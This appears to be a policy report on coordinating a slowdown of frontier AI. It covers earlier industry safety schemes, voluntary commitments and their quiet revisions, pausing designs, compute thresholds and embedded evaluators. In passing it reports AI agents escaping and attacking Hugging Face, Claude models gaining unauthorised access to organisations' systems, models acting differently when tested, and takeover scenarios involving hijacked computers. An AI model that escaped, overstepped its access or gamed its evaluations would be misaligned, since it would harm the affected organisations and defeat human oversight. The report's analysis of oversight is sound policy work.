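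Cooperation became harder once there was money to be made. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing rivals to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants. Companies did not depend on such grants and followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

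The guidelines did not stop new companies from forming either. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, began in 1976 and made human insulin in bacteria two years later. It built the gene from chemicals, a method that happened to face looser restrictions than using human DNA. A rival team from Harvard, which used human DNA, had to take its insulin work to a high-security laboratory in England.

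### DNA suppliers and the customers they turn away

Researchers can order custom-made DNA by mail, which creates a risk that somebody will order the pieces of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies that make this DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

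The missing 20% matters more than its size suggests, because a criminal refused by one supplier can try another. Dangerous customers will therefore tend to collect at the companies that do not screen orders. Those companies also save money. Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman warned in *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* (2015) that screening would take up a growing share of a supplier's costs as DNA became cheaper, because trained people still have to review the orders that software flags.

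Even companies that screen can miss a disguised order. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. So bringing the remaining companies into the consortium would not be enough unless somebody also tested how well its members screened.

The American government has tried to give suppliers a financial reason to screen. In 2024 the White House drew up rules that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, rewarding careful companies without banning the others. In May 2025 a new administration ordered a revision of the rules. New suppliers can enter the market without joining the consortium and can undercut its members by skipping the checks.

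### The cases side by side

| | Companies or groups taking part | Does one accident hurt all? | Who can punish? | Who sees private data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators (INPO) | 22, the whole industry | Yes, strongly | The NRC, insurers and INPO | INPO and the insurer, partly the NRC |
| American airlines | Dozens | Partly, through public fear of flying | The FAA | NASA and MITRE, without names |
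| Responsible Care before 2002 | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 | Yes, after Bhopal | The association, which never did | The association, but only members' assessments of themselves |
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Probably | Nobody at first, then the NIH | The NIH, for work it funded |
| DNA suppliers | About 80% of capacity | Probably | Few penalties | Each supplier sees only its own orders |

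The two schemes with the best safety records, in nuclear power and aviation, both had a regulator that could shut a company down. Similarly, Andrew King, who has studied such programmes for years, writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective ones rely on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Five cases cannot prove that outside pressure makes these schemes more effective. A regulator may also improve safety on its own, so the nuclear and aviation records do not show how much cooperation between companies added.

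### What carries over to AI

As with nuclear operators, only a few frontier developers would have to agree. They might also share the blame for an accident, which Askell and colleagues listed as a condition that favours cooperation. But in 1979 most nuclear utilities had a local monopoly, so their customers could not switch when a reactor closed for repairs. A frontier developer that delays a model can lose customers to a rival within weeks.

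That difference may matter less once a strong system is in place. Some American states later opened their electricity markets to competition, and INPO reports that operators kept sharing safety information. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that reactors did not become less safe after utilities sold them to companies that competed on price. But by the time of those sales, INPO and the NRC had been inspecting plants for about twenty years. AI developers would have to build such a system while they were already competing.

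As planned in late 2026, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no federal oversight and no agreed penalties, so it looks more like the early Responsible Care than like INPO. The adverse selection that King and Lenox found is a smaller danger with three prominent founding members than with 1,500 companies of every kind. Moral hazard remains a danger, since membership could reassure the public even if it didn't change what members did. Outsiders could discover that problem in the chemical industry only because the law made every large plant publish its emissions. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI developers publish nothing comparable about the care they take.

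Incident reporting is probably the easiest practice to copy. It slows nobody down, and developers already have near misses to learn from, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The aviation system suggests that a body other than the regulator should collect the reports, and that people who promptly report an honest mistake should not face a penalty. But airlines learn from thousands of flights a day in aircraft that change slowly. An AI developer might learn how last year's model failed just as a new model begins to fail in other ways. INPO's visits every two years would also be far too infrequent for models that improve at the rate METR measured.

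None of the industrial schemes limited how fast a company could invent something new. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes regulation modelled on the FAA, which must approve a new design before airlines can fly it. Such an agency could stop a dangerous model from reaching customers, but it would not stop a developer from training the model or using it internally, where recursive self-improvement would take place. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may eventually look more like nuclear materials that somebody could turn into a weapon, and may then need stricter rules.

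Asilomar is the closest precedent for slowing the research itself, and some of its features would be easy to imitate. The scientists named the experiments they would not do, called a meeting to decide what to do next, and let work resume in stages as precautions became available. Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing follows a similar pattern. But developers could not easily reproduce the scientists' position. Most of the biologists worked at universities and gave up a few months of research, whereas a developer that pauses gives up revenue it needs to repay its investors. In 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that scientists should settle such questions with the public early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field. Companies already dominate frontier training, and they have no common funder that could cut off their money, as the NIH could for the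 biologists.

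## What have AI developers agreed to so far, and have they kept to it?

The biologists of 1974 stopped some experiments because colleagues asked them to. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a similar request to AI developers, an open letter asking them to stop training any model more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and every leading developer would join, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No developer agreed and none paused. Google announced in May that it was training its first Gemini model, and Musk launched xAI in July.

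Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares alignment research on the weak models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But the letter's signatories also wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and that work did not depend on having stronger models.

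### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run). They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. None of the eight commitments restricted how fast a company could train models.

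The White House did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

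The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

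A company may have done more than it disclosed, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and a company has good reason to keep the details of its defences from thieves. The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed behaviour, because some companies would have done these things anyway.

The same problem arises with the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and which Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members are also large companies that build their own frontier models, so they already had more safety work to report.

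### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. As written, this was close to a promise to pause, but each company set that level itself and judged for itself whether a model had reached it.

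Twelve companies published a framework. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took six. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

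*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, so a much better framework was already feasible. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The small number of provable breaches is therefore only weak evidence that developers have kept their commitments.

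In March 2025, the Forum's members announced an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that cause concern. Outsiders cannot tell how much the members have shared.

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models are better documented, because both companies published their results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes. Each company let the other publish unflattering results about its models, but neither had promised to act on them.

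### Promises that developers rewrote

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. The most prominent case was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found a wider pattern. Zhu collected every available version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 individual commitments across twelve comparisons of successive versions. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments.

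Zhu then checked whether the developer's own account of each revision made clear that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. In 64% of cases, it did not. The figure was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. The table gives the results for five revisions from 2026.

| Developer | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly announced |
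|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments it had made regardless of what rivals did, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but did not do so for this revision, its largest. Google DeepMind and Meta went against the trend by strengthening more commitments than they weakened.

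Language models did most of the coding, and Zhu was the only person who checked it. When other models recoded a sample, they largely agreed on how commitments had changed but often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear enough, so the finding about direction is firmer than the one about disclosure. The counts also treat all commitments as equally important. A developer may have good reason to drop a rule that does not work, but an auditor who sees only the latest version of its commitments will not know that the standard used to be higher.

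### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that blamed competitive pressure for the lack of restraint in AI development. Its signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to pace automated AI development. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped. Their targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The petition had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

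The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately or specify when anyone should use the tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how this helped attract people who disagreed about nearly everything else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the statement, saying it played down the danger of human extinction.

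Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed it, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These signatories were a small minority but an unusually senior one, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. xAI was notably absent. The statement contained no commitments to keep, but it showed that many people inside rival companies wanted the option of slowing down.

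### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei went further on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the escape of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents whose aims were just as far from what their developer intended could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from current models, unlike those of 2023.

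He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. This was the only step a company could promise by itself, and Anthropic committed to it whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

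*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Altman agreed within hours that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk replied only "Dario is right", which committed xAI to nothing. Hassabis had already said in January that he favoured a pause, provided every competitor joined. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors in November, so both have begun to carry out the first step.

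President Trump rejected the idea. When reporters asked him about it in Ireland on 13 September, he blamed "very negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", as Hopkins (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed Down*. He also said slowing down would give China an advantage. The next day, according to Grech, he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Without his support, companies were unlikely to get the government help that Amodei's second step required.

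According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Microsoft made a different kind of promise that day by publishing a draft code under which its models must never resist shutdown, take on goals that nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Such a code governs how a model should behave, but leaves the company free to train the next one as quickly as it likes.

### The White House Accord

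On 29 September, Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino reports that the controls should cover both training and deployment, and address cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into other systems. An independent committee of each company's board should receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find.

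The accord's one improvement on the 2023 commitments is that auditors check whether companies comply. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord neither limits the speed of training nor penalizes companies that ignore it. The six signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum. The signatories accepted that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

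The accord originally had no deadlines. The signatories agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, where SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
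| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, and the same word appears in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so it was too soon to judge compliance.

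The task force could still recommend something stronger. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to consider how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's scientific advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models.

### Anthropic's delay

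On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. No security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

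Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

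Both descriptions can be right, because Amodei was describing the loss to Anthropic and Lifland the benefit to everyone. A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks. But Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the wait, and its rivals keep training, so the date when somebody first builds a dangerous model hardly changes. The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If better security prevents a theft of the weights, the delay could be worth much more.

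The waiting period attracted less attention but might slow progress more. Lifland estimates that if it remained in force while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These figures come from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful than the exact numbers. Anthropic can end either measure at any time.

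Anthropic's delay is also not the start of a general pause. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland's group disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China.

### What voluntary steps have achieved

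Voluntary promises have helped make some safety practices normal. Before 2023 no frontier developer had published a framework for catastrophic risks, and twelve companies now have. Legislators have also built on these documents, so promises that were too weak to restrain a company in 2024 could become part of rules strong enough to do so. As Zhu explains, California requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice has similar requirements for the companies that sign it.

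Openness about accidents has had quicker results. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, according to *Who Can Say No?*. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident. Airlines learn from one another's near misses similarly, but each AI company decided for itself what to look for and what to publish.

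The promises have done much less to restrain a company that wants to go ahead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that developers define safety, test their own models against that definition and interpret the results. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that outside observers thought weakened it, no external body could demand a justification or impose a consequence. Embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors may make such changes easier to discover, but neither can stop a company from making them.

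Developers have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice, such as publishing reports and joining forums. They have made larger sacrifices only individually, as when OpenAI paused training after the July incident and Anthropic postponed its next model. From the 2023 letter to early December 2026, no two frontier developers publicly agreed to slow their training together.

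## How would a rule on frontier training work, and how would it be checked?

A rule requiring developers to slow down together would have to specify what triggers it, what a developer must then do, how others can check compliance, and what ends the restriction. The main designs differ on all four points.

| Design | Trigger | Required action | Main check | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
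| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | All developers stop work on similar models | An auditor or regulator | The model passes harder tests |
| Compute threshold | Training takes more than a set amount of compute | Usually tests and reports | Records of chip use | Usually nothing |
| Waiting period | A developer finishes a much more capable model | Keep the model out of capability research | Logs of use inside the company | A date |
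| Risk cap | A developer wants to train or use a new model | Show that the risk is below a permitted level | Outside assessors study the evidence | The regulator accepts the case |

### Pausing after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes five steps: testing, a pause by the developer whose model fails, a pause by the others, an investigation, and a return to work.

Suppose an auditor tests a half-trained model at company A and finds that it can break into a typical hospital's network without help. Company A stops the training run, postpones the next one, and stops developing similar models. It also restricts customers' access to any similar models it has already released and publishes nothing about the methods behind them. The auditor notifies companies B and C. Company B is training a model of about the same size on similar data, so it stops too. Company C argues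 that its model is too small to count as similar. Company D published the weights of a comparable model last spring and cannot take them back, which is why Alaga and Schuett propose that participants keep the weights of frontier models private.

Company A cuts the model off from outside networks, guards its weights against theft and works with the auditor to find out why it failed. After retraining, the model refuses to help with break-ins, and the company plans to offer it to a few vetted customers first. The auditor then runs more varied and demanding tests than those the model failed, following Alaga and Schuett's suggestion that the bar for resuming be higher than the bar for stopping. The model passes after ten weeks, and everyone resumes the paused work.

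The main gap in the scheme, as the dispute with company C shows, is that Alaga and Schuett don't specify which models count as similar or how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this leaves open the hard question of what counts as sufficiently dangerous. A company that has fallen behind might also try to trigger a pause to catch up.

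The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make decisions.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
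| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the most feasible version but the least desirable. Under a pausing agreement, a developer could break the contract and pay the penalty, which might cost less than losing the lead. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising but doubt that companies would readily give one organisation so much power over them. The law could go as far as requiring companies to have a licence to train any frontier model.

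### Thresholds in training compute

Any of these rules must define which models it covers, and legislators have mostly done this by training compute, measured in operations (the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about a month.

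Under these laws, a developer that passes the threshold takes on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. None of the laws limits how much or how fast a company can train. A stricter law could use the same threshold to decide who needs a licence.

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A large run also leaves evidence, including purchase records, power bills and a building full of chips. Small companies cannot afford runs that large, so a high threshold would leave them out. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute works well as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, but that regulators should not rely on it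 alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

Better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective. At the rate Patel and Han measured, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train at the end of 2026 would take 10^25 by the middle of 2030. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule would then cover many ordinary products too. Even a fixed threshold already covers more models each year as budgets grow. GPT-4 was one of the first models above 10^25 operations in 2023, and by the middle of 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

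Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it work longer on each answer or by running many copies at once. A threshold for training compute doesn't count the compute used this way, but it can count reinforcement learning, as California's does. Counting only pretraining would have missed most of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but very different abilities. Distillation is another gap in the threshold, because it takes far less compute than training the original model did.

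In distributed training, a developer spreads one run over many sites. This makes the run harder to find but does not change whether a law applies, since the total number of operations is the same wherever the chips are. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold, so it is weak evidence that anyone could hide a frontier run this way.

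### Waiting periods and other speed limits

A compute threshold with paperwork requirements doesn't limit how fast a developer can proceed once it has met them. Amodei's outline for a federal law would therefore add a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is a shorter version of the same idea.

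Suppose a developer finishes such a model on 1 March. Its staff could immediately test the model and study its failures. But until some time between 30 April and 30 May, they could use only older models to help build the next one.

The waiting period slows research much more during a runaway acceleration than during steady progress, because its effect depends on how fast models are improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, the longest tasks a 60- to 90-day-old model can handle are about 32% to 43% shorter than the newest model's. For a 14-day-old model, the difference is only about 8%. If the doubling time fell to one month, a 90-day-old model could handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest model's.

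Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are the middle of a wide range. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, and calls this assumption generous. Under Amodei's wording, a developer might split one big improvement into several steps, each too small to count. Its staff could also use the new model for safety research and apply the results to capability research, since the two often share code and experiments. An inspector would need to see which model did which work inside the company and judge what the work was for.

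The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, would rather cap the compute that developers spend on AI research. A cap limits the number of experiments, whether people or AI systems design them. Inspectors could count chips, but they would still have to distinguish those used for research from those used to serve customers. The cap would also have to be tight, since modest cuts in research compute barely slowed the race in Gan's model.

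### Capping the risk

A waiting period ends on a set date, whether or not the developer has learned anything by then. Under a risk cap, a developer could continue only after making a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Outside assessors would look for flaws in the argument and estimate the remaining risk. A regulator would set the permitted level of risk and allow or refuse the next step. Developers would have a commercial reason to build better safeguards, because those with better safeguards could move faster.

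Nuclear regulators already use numbers like this. The NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such records for AI systems that escape human control. Suppose a regulator allowed the whole industry a 1% chance of catastrophe a year and divided it equally among five developers, giving each 0.2%. If competent assessors' estimates of one developer's risk ranged from 0.05% to 2%, the regulator couldn't tell whether that developer was under the cap, and its decision would depend on whose estimate it believed.

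Assessors already disagree with developers about simpler questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. Cotra, who has investigated incidents for METR, wants outsiders to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that the industry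 can use it to develop common standards.

Amodei is more confident that such judgments can work. He would have companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and let the government block either step if the danger to the public was unacceptable. A defined procedure would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland still expects disputes over these judgments because so little is known about how to measure the risk, but he would rather leave them to the government than trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

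### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check little of this from published documents. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and cited examiners who work inside banks as a precedent.

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, work on site all year at the largest American banks. They have a legal right to inspect the banks' affairs, and their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. They still miss problems, as they did in 2012, when traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost more than $6 billion even though the agency had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs.

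Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and sets conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company.

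METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how the redactions work. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose how much of its best evidence Anthropic had removed, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that might help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, and even a safety reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment. The redactions also hide Anthropic's internal progress from rivals, who need to see it according to Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator might solve this by telling rivals whether a company had kept to an agreed limit without revealing its methods.

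In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous critic Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them are socially close to employees of AI companies, as METR acknowledges, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. More staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could address the first two problems. The third is the main difference between METR and a bank examiner, and only a law like the one Amodei outlines could give METR authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, who must keep most of their findings confidential.

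OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
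| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with their raw reasoning, and selected tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | The internal workings of models |

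Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

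Transluce agreed to a six-week embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models matter most for pacing because they would carry out recursive self-improvement, yet the public would learn least about them.

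Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay protects the public when the problem is a security flaw, but it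 would mostly protect the company if the problem were a broken promise to slow down.

### What each kind of check would miss

Testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Testers can miss an ability because they did not find the right way to bring it out.

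Records of chips and electricity show how much computing a company did but not what it was for. They would not reveal a better algorithm, and a company could claim that computing used for research was used to serve customers. Logs of internal use would fill part of this gap if the company kept them honestly and the inspector could see all of them.

Whistleblowers can reveal a decision that no test or meter would show, such as an order to skip a safety evaluation. But they can report only what they know, and they may stay silent to protect their jobs or their shares in the company. As AI agents do more of the research, fewer people will know the details of any one project.

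Embedded evaluators can combine these kinds of evidence and ask about gaps, but they would miss anything outside the agreed scope and cannot report on a competitor that has not let them in. A regulator relying on them would therefore need a separate way to find large training runs at other companies, probably by tracking chips and data centres. Checking is even harder between countries.

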